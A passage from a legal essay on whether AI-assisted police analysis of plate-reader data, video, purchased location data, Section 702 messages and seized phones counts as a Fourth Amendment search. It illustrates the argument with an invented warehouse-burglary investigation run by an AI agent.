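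Robert Frommer, whose organization represents the Norfolk residents, told Smalley that the factors in *Chatrie* fit plate readers "to a T". Some do, since the cameras log everyone, the records let police look into the past, queries cost almost nothing, and drivers cannot legally hide their plates. The depth factor does not fit, because a camera cannot follow a driver into a clinic. *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026), by law professor Matthew Tokson, argues that recent decisions indicate the cameras are unconstitutional, a more confident conclusion than the case law so far allows.

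Courts will also have to decide how much of the network to consider. The judges in *Porter* and *Schmidt* looked at the cameras in one town, while Alaniz searched a national database. If the test is what police can reach, an officer in a town with ten cameras who can query 120,000 should be treated as having access to all 120,000.

### Video that software can search

Andrew Guthrie Ferguson makes a similar argument about cameras in general in *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* (2025), which examines police command centers where AI analyzes video from across a city. Chicago has more than 32,000 linked cameras. The software identifies people, vehicles, bags and clothing, so an analyst can find every man carrying an umbrella and trace their earlier movements, or receive an alert when something looks unusual.

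Ferguson first argues that the older cases on public exposure do not settle whether using the software is a search, because an officer watching a screen sees one scene at a time, whereas the software sorts everything in every scene into categories that police can query later. He then argues that *Carpenter* and *Jones* require courts to treat its use as a search because it allows long-term tracking of everyone.

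Part of his first step is doubtful. He describes object recognition as an active search in which the computer compares each image with a stored set of labeled images. A trained neural network generally doesn't consult its training images when it analyzes new video, and even if it did, a search in the computing sense is not necessarily one in the constitutional sense. His point about searchable records does not depend on this description. People had some practical privacy when nobody had time to watch the footage, and indexing removes that privacy even if the city installs no more cameras.

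*Carpenter* explicitly declined to question conventional security cameras, so a court would have to accept that cameras with added software are no longer conventional. The Baltimore decision helps Ferguson, since the planes also took ordinary photographs that became invasive when analysts could connect them. He concedes that legislation would be better.

### The warehouse burglaries

In the invented burglary case, the agent first queried the plate-reader network for vehicles that had passed near the warehouses, then pulled a month of movements for each of the 60 it found.

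Under Hill's reasoning, the second step probably involves 60 warrantless searches, since a month of sightings is what Alaniz obtained about Kyle. The agent had a better reason for looking than Alaniz did, but that matters to whether it could get a warrant, not to whether a search took place. Lewis would presumably find no search. The judge in *Schmidt* would want to know how many cameras the county had and where they stood.

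The first step is harder because Hill objected to tracking people over an extended period, and a list of cars near a warehouse on a few nights covers very little time. But the query works like the geofence in *Chatrie*, where police chose a place and used a database to find out who had been there. The query is also a search if plate-reader databases are protected, but neither step is a search if they are not.

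Short retention periods could limit how much data an agent combines more than any of the rulings do. If the county kept its data for seven days, the agent could not retrieve a month of anyone's movements. But it could run the same query every week and save the results. In Norfolk, the 21-day limit did not apply to data that police had downloaded.

### Joining records that are each unprotected

*Chatrie* protects one type of record, but the agent is useful because it combines different types. Suppose it used plate sightings that a court had found too sparse to protect, along with subpoenaed card payments, utility bills, arrest records and public social media posts. Under existing rules, obtaining each of these is probably not a search. A court that followed Kerr and considered each step separately would find no search, even if the combined records covered a month of a driver's life and revealed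 more than the two hours of data in *Chatrie*.

A court that wanted to find a search would have some support. The Fourth Circuit counted the other techniques police could use to identify the people who appeared as dots, and the Norfolk judge was willing to consider sightings together with other evidence. But both courts were asking whether police could reconstruct someone's movements. Neither decision addresses combined records that reveal an illness or a debt but little about where the person went.

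The court would then have to decide which records to count together. Counting everything the agent consulted would make ordinary detective work look like a search, since detectives have always compared bank records with witness statements. Counting only records of the same type would miss most of what the agent does. A time limit would not help, since the agent might assemble its profile in a minute from years-old records.

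Software makes one of Kerr's objections easier to meet. He joked about a device that tells officers when they have combined too many observations, but an agent can log every query and stop at a set limit. Someone would still have to choose the limit, and neither *Maynard* nor *Chatrie* sets one for records of different kinds.

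## Is it a search if only software looks, or if it only infers?

In the invented warehouse case, the agent reviewed a month of movements for each of 60 vehicles, but the detective saw only a list of eight names. Only software examined the records of at least 52 drivers, so the government could argue that it never searched them. It could also argue that the agent's conclusion about the man at the addiction clinic was not a search, because the agent only reasoned from data the police already had. Courts have much more precedent on the first argument than on the second.

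### Whether a person has to look

The first argument draws on Orin Kerr's 2005 Harvard Law Review article on computer searches, which proposed that police search a computer when they expose its data to a person, for instance by displaying it on a screen. Computers copy and process files constantly, so counting every operation as a search would be unworkable. On this view, a file also reveals no information if nobody sees it.

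The proposal seems to leave a loophole, since police could copy everyone's messages and not read them yet. Kerr later addressed this in *Fourth Amendment Seizures of Computer Data* (2010), arguing that copying data can be a seizure even if no one looks at it, provided the copying interrupts the data's possession or transmission. Police may therefore need a justification to copy an email in transit, even before anyone opens it.

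Matthew Tokson started from a similar premise in a 2011 article, *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, but used it to widen protection. He argued that people lose privacy when other people see their information, not when a machine handles it. On this view, someone whose email passes through a company's servers has not given up privacy in it, and the third-party doctrine should not apply.

In *Smith*, the Supreme Court treated automatic switching equipment like a human operator. To defend an AI investigator, the government would have to argue that a machine is not like a person when police use it. The best way to reconcile these positions is that the phone company was free to record the numbers and have an employee look at them. But a police department that stores what its AI agent has read is also free to look at it, so the government's difficulty remains.

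The opposing view is that an agent that can understand records and act on them does what a human searcher does. If police hired a contractor to read every diary in a town and report only the names of burglars, the contractor would have searched the diaries. In *Chatrie*, Justice Gorsuch defined searching as looking "over or through for the purpose of finding something", which describes what the agent did with the 60 movement histories.

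Defenders of the human-observation view would answer that the contractor now knows his neighbors' secrets and could repeat them, whereas software has no curiosity and no one to tell. This distinction is fair for a program that discards what it reads, but weaker for an agent that keeps logs, since an officer can later ask it what it found.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has already had to draw a line of this kind in rules it approved for the National Security Agency in 2023, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review. The rules exempt automated "processing", such as labeling and organizing messages, from the limits on querying them. The exemption ends when software presents information for a person to inspect, or makes "affirmative use" of it without human inspection. The court said it made no difference whether a person or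 an algorithm did the inspecting, and worried about an algorithm putting an American on a no-fly list without any human involvement.

The note accepts that software can cause harm without a human go-between, but still defends a version of the human-observation view. It argues that information has no effect while it stays inside an automated system, and that the law should intervene when the system produces something observable. The no-fly listing meets that test because its effects are visible. The agent's list of suspects would meet it too, but the discarded histories of the other 52 drivers would not.

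The intelligence court was applying a surveillance statute and asking whether the procedures were reasonable, so its ruling does not decide what counts as a search in a burglary case. Its "affirmative use" standard would still suit an AI investigator better than the note's standard. The agent used each result to choose its next query, so it was using people's records to investigate long before the detective saw anything.

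### What a drug dog reveals

The strongest precedents for holding that a limited machine examination is not a search involve dog sniffs and chemical tests. In *United States v. Place* (1983), drug agents at a New York airport took a traveler's luggage and had a trained dog smell it. The Supreme Court said the sniff was not a search because the agents didn't open the bags and the sniff "discloses only the presence or absence of narcotics". Place still won because the agents had kept his luggage for 90 minutes before the test.

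The Court applied the same reasoning to a chemical test in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Federal Express employees opened a damaged package, found plastic bags of white powder hidden in a tube and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. An agent tested a trace of the powder and found that it was cocaine. The test could show only whether the powder was cocaine, not whether it was sugar or talcum powder. Since nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing cocaine, the Court held that the test was not a search.

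In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), a state trooper stopped Roy Caballes for speeding, and a second trooper walked a drug dog around the car while the first wrote a warning. The dog alerted at the trunk, where the troopers found marijuana. The Supreme Court found no Fourth Amendment violation. It distinguished *Kyllo*, reasoning that a thermal imager can detect lawful activity in a home, whereas a drug dog responds only to contraband, which no one has a right to possess.

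Justice David Souter objected that "the infallible dog" was a legal fiction. He cited evidence that dogs in artificial tests gave false alerts between 12.5 and 60 percent of the time. A false alert exposes an innocent person to a full search, so the sniff is harmless only if it is accurate. The objection applies at least as strongly to software that ranks suspects, because it is possible that nobody has measured its error rate.

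In his *Jacobsen* dissent, Justice Brennan imagined a device that could detect cocaine from a distance, and warned that police could drive through a neighborhood and identify every house that contained some. The majority relied on how little the test revealed about one person and did not consider how many people police might test.

Even without these objections, the dog cases would cover very little of what an AI investigator does. A dog responds to the contraband itself, while an AI investigator draws inferences from lawful conduct, such as a driver passing a warehouse at night, owning used power tools or stopping at a clinic. *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), a Harvard Law Review note, opens with an algorithm that flags a man who has bought fertilizer and a large truck and emailed an address in Lebanon. Each of these acts was lawful, but the combination resembled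 a crime. An agent then pulls his bank records, purchases and phone contacts, and learns that he was asking his uncle for advice about expanding his farm.

Software that could report only contraband would be closer to a drug-sniffing dog. The best existing example is software that checks files against known images of child sexual abuse.

### Files that no person has opened

Google, Microsoft and other companies scan customers' files by computing a short code, called a hash, from each file and comparing it with the hashes of images that someone has already identified as illegal. Identical files have the same hash. Some systems also catch altered copies by using hashes that stay similar when an image changes slightly. When a file matches, the company reports it to a national clearinghouse, which forwards the report to police. Often nobody at the company has opened that particular file.

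The companies' scans are usually outside the Fourth Amendment because the companies run them for their own reasons. The dispute is over whether a police officer may then open the file without a warrant. *Jacobsen* also governs this point. The Court held that the federal agent did not search the package by looking into it again after the employees had opened it, because there was a "virtual certainty" that he would learn nothing significant beyond what they had told him. Under this private-search rule, police may repeat a private party's search but not go beyond it.

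Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a hash match counts as the earlier search. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit held that a detective could open files that Microsoft's software had matched, comparing opening them to the chemical test of the powder. The Sixth Circuit agreed in a 2020 case about files that Google had flagged, reasoning that hashing is reliable enough to make the contents virtually certain. The defendant in that case had not challenged its reliability.

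The Ninth Circuit rejected that view in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google's software had flagged four images that Luke Wilson attached to emails, and Google reported them with a label for their general category. A federal agent opened all four without a warrant and described them in detail to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home. The court held that the agent had gone beyond Google's search because he learned what the pictures showed, not just their category, and looked at files that no one at Google had opened. It did not matter that a Google employee had once viewed an identical copy belonging to someone else, because Fourth Amendment rights are personal.

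A California appeals court had already upheld Wilson's state conviction, finding no Fourth Amendment violation on the same facts. The Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Maher* (2024), but allowed the evidence under the good-faith exception.

*Wilson* is the better reading of *Jacobsen* on the facts, since the package in *Jacobsen* was the same one the employees had opened. But the *Wilson* court did not hold that a machine can never conduct a private search. It compared what the machine had conveyed with what the officer learned by looking. This creates an odd incentive once companies replace hashing with AI models that can describe an image or summarize an email. The more of a file the software reveals, the less a police officer learns by opening it, and the weaker the customer's argument that opening it was a new search.

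The private-search rule does not help the government when police run the software themselves. In the warehouse case, police had no earlier private search to repeat, so the government would need another reason why the agent's reading was not a search.

### Measuring a search by its filter

In *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2026) asks how large a search is when police run a query through a huge database and receive a short list of hits. He considers measuring it by the size of the database, the filter's setting or the filter's output. He argues for relying mainly on the setting, because it determines what a person can learn about the data from the output.

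Suppose police ask Google for every phone within 150 meters of a credit union during one hour, and then for every phone in Virginia during a year. Google may have to go through the same database both times, but the second request reveals far more, so the amount of data scanned is a poor measure of what police learn. The output alone would also be a poor measure, because an officer who asks whether a particular woman visited an abortion clinic last month learns something private even if the search returns no results. Kerr's test accounts for this because it covers information exposed "expressly or implicitly".

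In his *Chatrie* brief, Kerr compared data that does not match a filter to luggage that a drug dog passes without alerting. Police learn nothing of interest from the fact that a phone somewhere in the world was outside a small circle. He wrote that a filter is "dumb" and checks for a match much as a lock checks a key. He added that the number of records a company must check depends on how it designed its network, and that police power should not depend on a private company's storage choices.

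This answered the Fifth Circuit's ruling that geofence warrants are general warrants. That court still upheld the refusal to exclude the evidence, as Criminal Legal News points out in *Beyond Geofence Warrants*. Patton also argues for judging geofence warrants by their filters in *Privacy at the Perimeter*. On the other side, Butler, Iorio and colleagues (2026) began their argument for Chatrie in *Brief of Amici Curiae Law & Technology and Fourth Amendment Scholars* with the order that compelled the provider to search.

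Kerr suggested in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Final Version, "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"* (2026) that the Supreme Court could use *Chatrie* to settle whether a scan is a search. The Court instead left the validity of the first step, the scan, to the Fourth Circuit, and only Gorsuch called the scan a search. The majority stressed what police could "access", which may help someone who argues that the scan itself matters. But it was deciding whether a short record is protected once police have it, and officers had looked at Chatrie's record.

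Kerr's approach is sensible for ordinary queries. A phone company that checks a billion rows to find one customer's number has not invaded the privacy of everyone else in the table. But Kerr recognizes a limit, noting in his brief that a warrant for the contents of unknown accounts raises very different concerns from a warrant for locations. A filter that reads private messages for meaning would exceed that limit.

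### Dragnets that show police only the suspect

Bambauer (2024), in *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, defines a filtered dragnet as an automated search that starts from the details of a crime and meets two requirements. It must keep police from learning anything about a person until the data matches the crime closely enough to make that person's guilt highly probable. It must then withhold facts about the suspect that are unrelated to the crime. A drug dog can't meet the second requirement, since officers who get an alert still have to rummage through the bag.

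Few current tools qualify. Geofence searches usually expose innocent bystanders, and a search for a suspect's relatives in a DNA database identifies people who are certainly not the culprit. Bambauer thinks better data will solve this problem. For example, police investigating several linked crimes could ask only for phones present at every scene, which may leave a single match.

She argues that such systems would protect privacy better than ordinary detective work, which exposes many innocent people to questioning. But she worries that they would catch almost everyone who breaks the law. American criminal law covers so much minor conduct, and punishes it so heavily, that near-perfect detection would leave people at the mercy of officials who choose whom to prosecute. She would therefore require police to use these systems evenhandedly, and would allow arrests only for conduct serious enough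 to deserve them.

Bambauer argues persuasively that privacy is not the only interest at stake. Her argument that privacy would survive depends on police building systems that meet both requirements, and an AI investigator makes each one harder to meet.

### When the agent changes the filter

Both theories assume that someone has set the filter before the search begins. The warehouse agent's first query fits that assumption, since it searched for vehicles that had passed near at least two of the warehouses on the nights in question. Under Kerr's test, this was a narrow filter, and other cars in the database were like the luggage the dog ignored.

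The agent then wrote new filters from what it had found, requesting every sighting of each of the 60 vehicles over a month. That filter setting covers home, work, worship and everything else a driver did within range of a camera, so a court applying Kerr's test to this query alone would see a broad examination of 60 people. But the detective saw neither the query nor its results. A court that looked only at what finally reached her would see eight names with short explanations. The theory needs a rule about which stage a court should examine, and when an agent runs hundreds of queries, that choice may decide the case.

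Kerr's reason for disregarding records that don't match also fails here. A simple filter extracts no information from such records, but the agent interpreted each driver's movements, compared them with other data and decided whom to drop. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* reports that Kerr leaves AI queries out of his test because a model's workings are opaque, although his abstract lists them among the applications he considers. That is a substantial exception for a theory about future searches.

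The simplest fix would be to judge every query the agent runs as if an officer had typed it. The department could not then keep a query from counting as a search by routing the results through software, and the agent's logs would provide evidence of what it queried. But a long investigation might produce thousands of queries, and a judge would still have to decide how much the agent's interpretation added to each one.

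The agent does worse under Bambauer's requirements. If one burglar broke into all five warehouses, at least seven of the eight people on the list are innocent, so the list falls far below the probability she requires. The list also discloses the clinic visits. The department could tell the agent to report only relevant facts, but the agent had judged the visits relevant because they suggested a need for money. A relevance filter offers little protection if the software that uses a fact also decides whether it is relevant.

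Changing filters also makes false matches more likely. Suppose each pattern would wrongly fit an innocent driver one time in a thousand. Testing one pattern on 60 drivers would rarely flag anyone by mistake, but testing 50 patterns takes 3,000 comparisons and should produce about three false matches. An agent that keeps adjusting its theory until someone fits will probably find someone, and if it reports only the last pattern, the match will look much stronger than it is. A drug dog's error rate is meaningful because the dog looks for the same smells every time, while this agent keeps changing what it looks for.

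An agent could also drift from one crime to another. Bambauer's system looks for the person who committed a known crime, not for crimes a known person has committed. The warehouse agent began with the burglaries, but once it had a driver's movements, it could have noticed that he was buying drugs or driving without a license and pursued that instead. Police could forbid this, but the protection would then come from the prohibition instead of the filter that is supposed to provide it.

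### Whether a conclusion can be a search

The second gap remains even if a court treats all of the agent's reading as the detective's own. If police lawfully held the movement records, the court would still have to decide whether they searched the clinic patient by inferring from those records that he was in treatment.

Under existing law, the answer is probably no. The justices agreed in *Kyllo* that an inference is not in itself a search, and other cases require officers to draw inferences. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), for example, an officer who stops someone must be able to justify the stop with specific facts and rational inferences from them. It would be strange to require police to draw inferences and then treat doing so as an intrusion.

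*Arizona v. Hicks* (1987) suggests that the Court would distinguish exposing hidden information from using information already in view. Police lawfully entered an apartment after someone fired a bullet through its floor, and an officer noticed expensive stereo equipment that he suspected was stolen. He moved a turntable to read its serial number and phoned the number in. The Court held that moving the turntable was a search because it exposed something hidden, but that reading and recording numbers already in view would not have been. On that reasoning, checking a visible address against a public list of clinics is not a search.

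A rule against inferences would also be very hard to apply. Detectives draw conclusions all day without recording them, and a judge could not tell when a conclusion became too revealing. Kerr made a related point about the mosaic theory in his *Chatrie* brief, where he wrote that "the invasiveness of new facts always depends on what else we know". An officer who already knew that the driver had a drug conviction might learn much less from the clinic visits than a stranger would.

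The best argument on the other side comes from cases about blood and DNA. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which concerned drug and alcohol tests for railroad workers, the Supreme Court treated the chemical analysis of a blood sample as a further invasion of privacy, separate from drawing the blood. In *Maryland v. King* (2013), it allowed police to take DNA from people arrested for serious crimes to identify them. The majority relied partly on the fact that the stretches of DNA the laboratory examined did not reveal medical traits, and said that testing for a predisposition to disease would raise additional privacy concerns.

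These cases show that police who lawfully hold something can still need a separate justification to extract a hidden fact from it. *Riley v. California* (2014) applied the same principle to data, holding that officers who lawfully seize a phone during an arrest generally need a warrant to search it. Someone defending the clinic patient could argue that a month of raw sightings is like a blood sample, because it means nothing to a person until a process extracts the diagnosis.

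The government would reply that a laboratory measures something nobody has observed, while the agent only connected times and places already in the records. This is a good reply in the clinic example, because any detective who read the man's movements would have noticed the weekday stops and looked up the address. The comparison with a blood test is much stronger when a person reading the records wouldn't see the conclusion, as when a model predicts an illness from small changes in when someone sleeps, shops and drives. But a legal test based on how hard the inference was would protect people more from better software than from obvious deductions, even when both reveal the same illness.

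Ignoring inferences altogether is also somewhat inconsistent, because the Court already counts them when it decides whether obtaining data is a search. A location record contains only coordinates and times. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* protected such records largely because police could infer details of a person's health, politics and relationships from them. In *Carpenter*, the government argued that its records were too imprecise to place the defendant at a crime scene without further deduction. The Court answered that it had already rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search".

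For records covered by those two cases, a separate rule about inference may be unnecessary, since police already need a warrant to get the records. The rule would matter most for data that police can obtain without a warrant, such as utility bills, card payments and sparse plate sightings. The possible inferences from such data did not persuade courts to protect it, often because the judge was considering one type of record read by a human. An agent can combine several types of record and draw the inference later, after the point at which a court would have considered it.

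The two gaps also affect each other. Police may reason freely from facts they lawfully know, but the government argues that nobody knows what only a machine has read. If the agent's reading gave police knowledge of the 60 drivers' movements, the reading was an act of the police, and a court must decide whether those records were protected. If it did not, the police learned nothing about the clinic patient until the detective received the list, and the first thing they learned was that he was being treated for addiction. A court could still rule against him because he drove to the clinic on public roads. But it would have to ask whether he could reasonably expect his treatment to stay private, which is a harder question for the government than whether he could expect his license plate to stay private.

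## May an agent freely use data the government already holds or buys?

Police already held, or could buy, most of what the warehouse agent read. The department had bought the location records and still had a copy of a phone's data from an old drug case. The Fourth Amendment regulates searches and seizures, and courts usually treat both as finished once police have the data, so officers can mostly query it however they like.

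A federal appeals court applied this view to DNA in *Boroian v. Mueller* (2010). Martin Boroian had to give a blood sample while on probation, and the FBI kept his DNA profile in a national database after his sentence ended. Software regularly compares the stored profiles with DNA from new crime scenes. The court held that keeping a lawfully obtained profile and running these comparisons did not amount to a new search.

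Such a profile is useful for little beyond identifying who left a sample, whereas stored messages and location records can answer almost any question, including ones nobody had in mind when police obtained them. Until recently, an officer needed some reason to spend a day rereading an old file, but an agent could check every stored file against every new crime report each night. It would find more over time, because each new record can give meaning to older ones.

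### Searching messages the government already has

The main case that treats a later query as its own Fourth Amendment event involves foreign intelligence surveillance. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, let intelligence agencies require American companies to hand over the calls and emails of foreigners abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the agencies' procedures once a year, so they did not need a court order for each target.

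The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When an American wrote to a target, the agencies got the American's messages too, and the FBI could then search for them without a warrant. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy group that wants a warrant rule, lists past searches for protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

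Federal authorities arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident, in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. The government revealed only later that some of its evidence was derived from Section 702 surveillance.

In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that the government may collect, without a warrant, emails between an American and a foreign target. But it treated searching the stored emails for that American as a separate Fourth Amendment search that must also be reasonable. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) sets out the court's reasons. *Riley v. California* had already required a warrant to search a phone that police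 had lawfully seized. The surveillance program collected so many emails that searching them at will began to resemble using a general warrant. And an agent who searches for a known American could get around the ban on targeting Americans.

The court was also more troubled by the FBI searching the intelligence agencies' much larger databases than by an FBI agent searching the bureau's own files, which it thought was "arguably analogous to traditional law enforcement techniques". The record did not show what queries agents had run, so the court sent the case back.

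The trial court's ruling, which became public in January 2025, was the first to hold that such a query generally requires a warrant. The court reasoned that the government could otherwise build up a store of messages to be "searched on demand without limitation". The government invoked an exception for foreign intelligence, which depends partly on whether getting a warrant would hinder the collection of urgent information. But agents had run the queries over many months, and the court found it "simply inconceivable" that getting a warrant would have hindered the queries.

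Hasbajrami still lost. The agents had followed court-approved procedures in 2011, so the good-faith exception let the evidence in. The Second Circuit heard his second appeal on April 28, 2026, according to the ACLU (2026).

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court disagrees with the trial court. It held in 2024 that a query about an American is not a separate Fourth Amendment event, and that the program's rules as a whole make such queries reasonable. The law review note *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* sides with the surveillance court, arguing that messages collected for intelligence purposes reveal a much narrower part of someone's life than a phone does. An article in Lawfare, a national security publication, adds that a query collects no new data.

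The point about the program's rules gives local police little support. A city's recorded jail calls, license plate sightings and phone copies are not limited by a foreign-intelligence purpose, and no court approves the procedures for searching them.

The intelligence agencies' practical objection to a warrant rule also applies to AI investigators. The agencies say they often search for information about an American as a first step in detecting a threat, when they may not yet have probable cause. An AI investigator is most useful at that stage, so a warrant rule would block much of its exploratory work, which critics of the rule see as a drawback and supporters as a benefit.

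### What Congress did in 2026

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, after Congress failed to renew it. Little changed at first, because existing orders stay in force until they run out and the surveillance court had approved another year in March. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. In *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the Congressional Research Service describes one bill that would restore the law unchanged and another that would add a warrant requirement for queries about Americans. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defense bill.

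The two sides disagree about whether internal controls work. By the FBI's own count, its queries about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Klein (2026) told a Senate committee that Congress's 2024 reforms were working and that Congress should not require a court order for FBI queries.

The Brennan Center answers that the figures are incomplete. In August 2024, Justice Department overseers learned that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that searched for Americans' messages without counting the searches, recording the reasons for them or getting the required approvals. The government shut the tool down in early 2025. According to press reports the center cites, the surveillance court found in March 2026 that the FBI had been using another such tool, and that the NSA and CIA had similar ones. The ruling was still secret in late October, when Laperruque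 (2026) accused the administration of breaking the law to hide the ruling in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*

The public does not know whether the filters use AI. They are a warning either way, because the legal duties applied to a "query" and the software did much the same thing under another name.

### Whether AI runs the queries

AI tools probably help with Section 702 searches, but the public record does not show that they start searches on their own. In 2024, the surveillance court approved a classified CIA system that automatically mines Section 702 data as it arrives but returns results only when an analyst enters a query. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* suggests that this system works roughly like a search engine built on a language model.

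According to the note, the court's rulings in effect require a person to start each query and justify it beforehand with facts, and current AI probably could not write such a justification without first reading the protected messages. If these rules applied to the warehouse agent, it would have had to wait for the detective before each new query.

### Buying data instead of demanding it

Agencies can also buy location data. Phone apps pass their users' locations to data brokers, which sell them. FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed in early 2026 that the bureau buys Americans' location data, according to a Senate speech by Wyden, a Democrat who has long campaigned for surveillance reform (*Wyden Warns of AI-Powered Surveillance*, 2026). Wyden also named the Pentagon and two immigration agencies as buyers.

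The government maintains that buying data is not a search. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercially available data. The argument has some force because *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concerned companies that the government had ordered to hand over records, whereas a broker sells willingly, and to private customers too. The user also agreed to let the app share the data, so the government can invoke the third-party doctrine.

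In *Chatrie*, the court refused to treat an opt-in as a surrender of privacy, which weakens the argument that the government may buy location data because users agreed to share it. Someone who shares a location with a weather app wants a forecast and has probably never heard of the broker that sells the data. If that person keeps a protected interest when police order a company to produce the record, it is hard to see why that interest would end when the government buys the record instead.

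But *Chatrie* did not involve a sale, and the Fourth Amendment does not restrict what a company chooses to do with its records. The government could also rely on the private-search rule from *Jacobsen*, but that rule may not help much, because a broker that sells millions of coordinates has usually not worked out whose home each phone returns to at night. A police department that does this learns more than the broker knew.

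The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have required police and intelligence agencies to get a court order for such data instead of buying it. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* takes the vote as a sign that such limits are politically viable. The Senate never voted on the bill, and it died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

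Wyden and his allies have included a similar ban in their Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026, along with a warrant rule for Section 702. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026), which supports renewing Section 702, objects that the bill repackages ideas Congress rejected in 2024. That objection is fair for the warrant rule, but the House had approved the ban on purchases.

AI makes purchased data much more revealing. In his speech, Wyden quoted the chief executive of a large AI company, whom he did not name, on the company's Defense Department contract. The executive warned that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". Wyden had asked several leading AI companies whether agencies could use their products to analyze bulk data about Americans, and he said none denied it. The Pentagon has since made deals to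 run commercial language models on its classified networks, according to Just Security, a law and policy site.

### Bank records and traffic stops

In September 2026, 404 Media reported that Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams were using financial data to pick out people with unusual transactions. The units pass the results to local police, who pull these people over. EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* says that the agency will not explain how it got the data. It is unclear how much of the analysis is automated.

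*The Highway Tip Sheet* (Uncovered Investigates, 2026) describes the Montana traffic stop that brought the story to light. A state trooper pulled over Kyle Olson on Interstate 90 and gave an obstructed license plate as the reason. Records show that a federal intelligence referral preceded the stop.

Under *Miller*, the Fourth Amendment does not protect bank records, although the Right to Financial Privacy Act may limit how a federal agency gets them. The stop is also easy to defend. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a stop is lawful if the officer had probable cause to believe the driver broke a traffic law, whatever the officer's real motive. Prosecutors can therefore justify a stop like Olson's by pointing to the license plate, and a judge may never hear about the financial analysis.

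Plate-reader data can lead to stops in the same way. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over* (Stanley, 2026) reports the account of Grace Knowles, whom an officer stopped during a road trip in September 2025. He told her that he worked with the FBI and that scanning her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns". He had also doubted that she had been in New Orleans, because the system showed no sightings of her there. If her account is right, he treated a gap in camera coverage as evidence that she was lying.

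### Seized phones and leftover files

Courts have been stricter about seized devices. Police usually copy a whole phone or hard drive to find the data their warrant covers, so they also hold a lot of data it does not cover.

In *People v. Hughes* (2020), Michigan police copied the contents of a man's phone under a warrant to search it for evidence of drug dealing. About a month later, a detective went back to the copy to look for evidence that he had taken part in an armed robbery. The Michigan Supreme Court held that this violated the Fourth Amendment because the drug warrant did not authorize a search for evidence of a different crime. A federal judge in South Dakota reached a similar result in *United States v. Hulscher* (2017), where a firearms agent had obtained a copy of phone data that local police had extracted in a forgery investigation.

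The law is less settled on how long police may keep files that fall outside a warrant. In *United States v. Ganias*, Army investigators copied an accountant's hard drives in 2003 while looking into two of his clients. They kept everything, including his own financial records, and in 2006 tax investigators got a warrant to search the copies for evidence against him. A Second Circuit panel held in 2014 that the government had no right to keep the unrelated files for so long. The full court set that ruling aside in 2016 and upheld the accountant's conviction on good-faith grounds, without deciding whether keeping the files was lawful.

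### The burglary agent's bought records and seized phone

The agent searched the purchased location records for phones that had been near the warehouses, then looked up where each phone was overnight. Since *Chatrie* would cover an order to an app company for the same information, a court would first have to decide whether buying it made a difference.

If the payment did not matter, the court would have to decide whether the search was the purchase or the query. If it was the purchase, and the department bought the file before the burglaries, then the department searched everyone in the file before there was a burglary to investigate, and no magistrate could have found probable cause. If it was the query, as in *Hasbajrami*, the department could keep the file and apply for a warrant whenever it wanted to use it. Courts would probably find the second approach easier to accept, but it leaves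 police holding records of the movements of everyone in the file.

The rule on the seized phone is clearer. The department's warrant covered evidence of drug crimes, so under *Hughes* the agent needed a second warrant to search the phone for burglars. The government could answer that police were only rereading their own files, which the Second Circuit thought might be ordinary police work. That answer is weak here because a phone contains far more than a case file, and the department had permission to look for only one kind of evidence in it. A magistrate would probably have refused a second warrant, since nothing connected the drug suspect to the burglaries.

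Even so, the two drivers whose names were in the phone's contacts would probably gain nothing from the violation. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, and the phone belonged to someone else. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), the Supreme Court refused to exclude documents that tax investigators had copied from a banker's stolen briefcase, because the briefcase was not the defendant's. The phone's owner could object to the search, but the police do not suspect him of the burglaries, so he may never face a trial where the objection would matter. If an agent compares a suspect's name with every phone the department has ever copied, nearly all of those phones will belong to other people, so the suspect will rarely be able to challenge the search.

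## Where does the reasonable-expectation test break down?

Whether police conduct a search when they buy a location file or let an AI agent reread a seized phone depends on the reasonable-expectation test from *Katz*. The first half of the test, whether the person actually expected privacy, has almost no effect. Orin Kerr studied cases decided in 2012 and reports, in an abstract reposted by the privacy site PogoWasRight, that most opinions applying *Katz* never mentioned the first half. He found that judges who mentioned it usually didn't apply it, and that it made no difference when they applied it.

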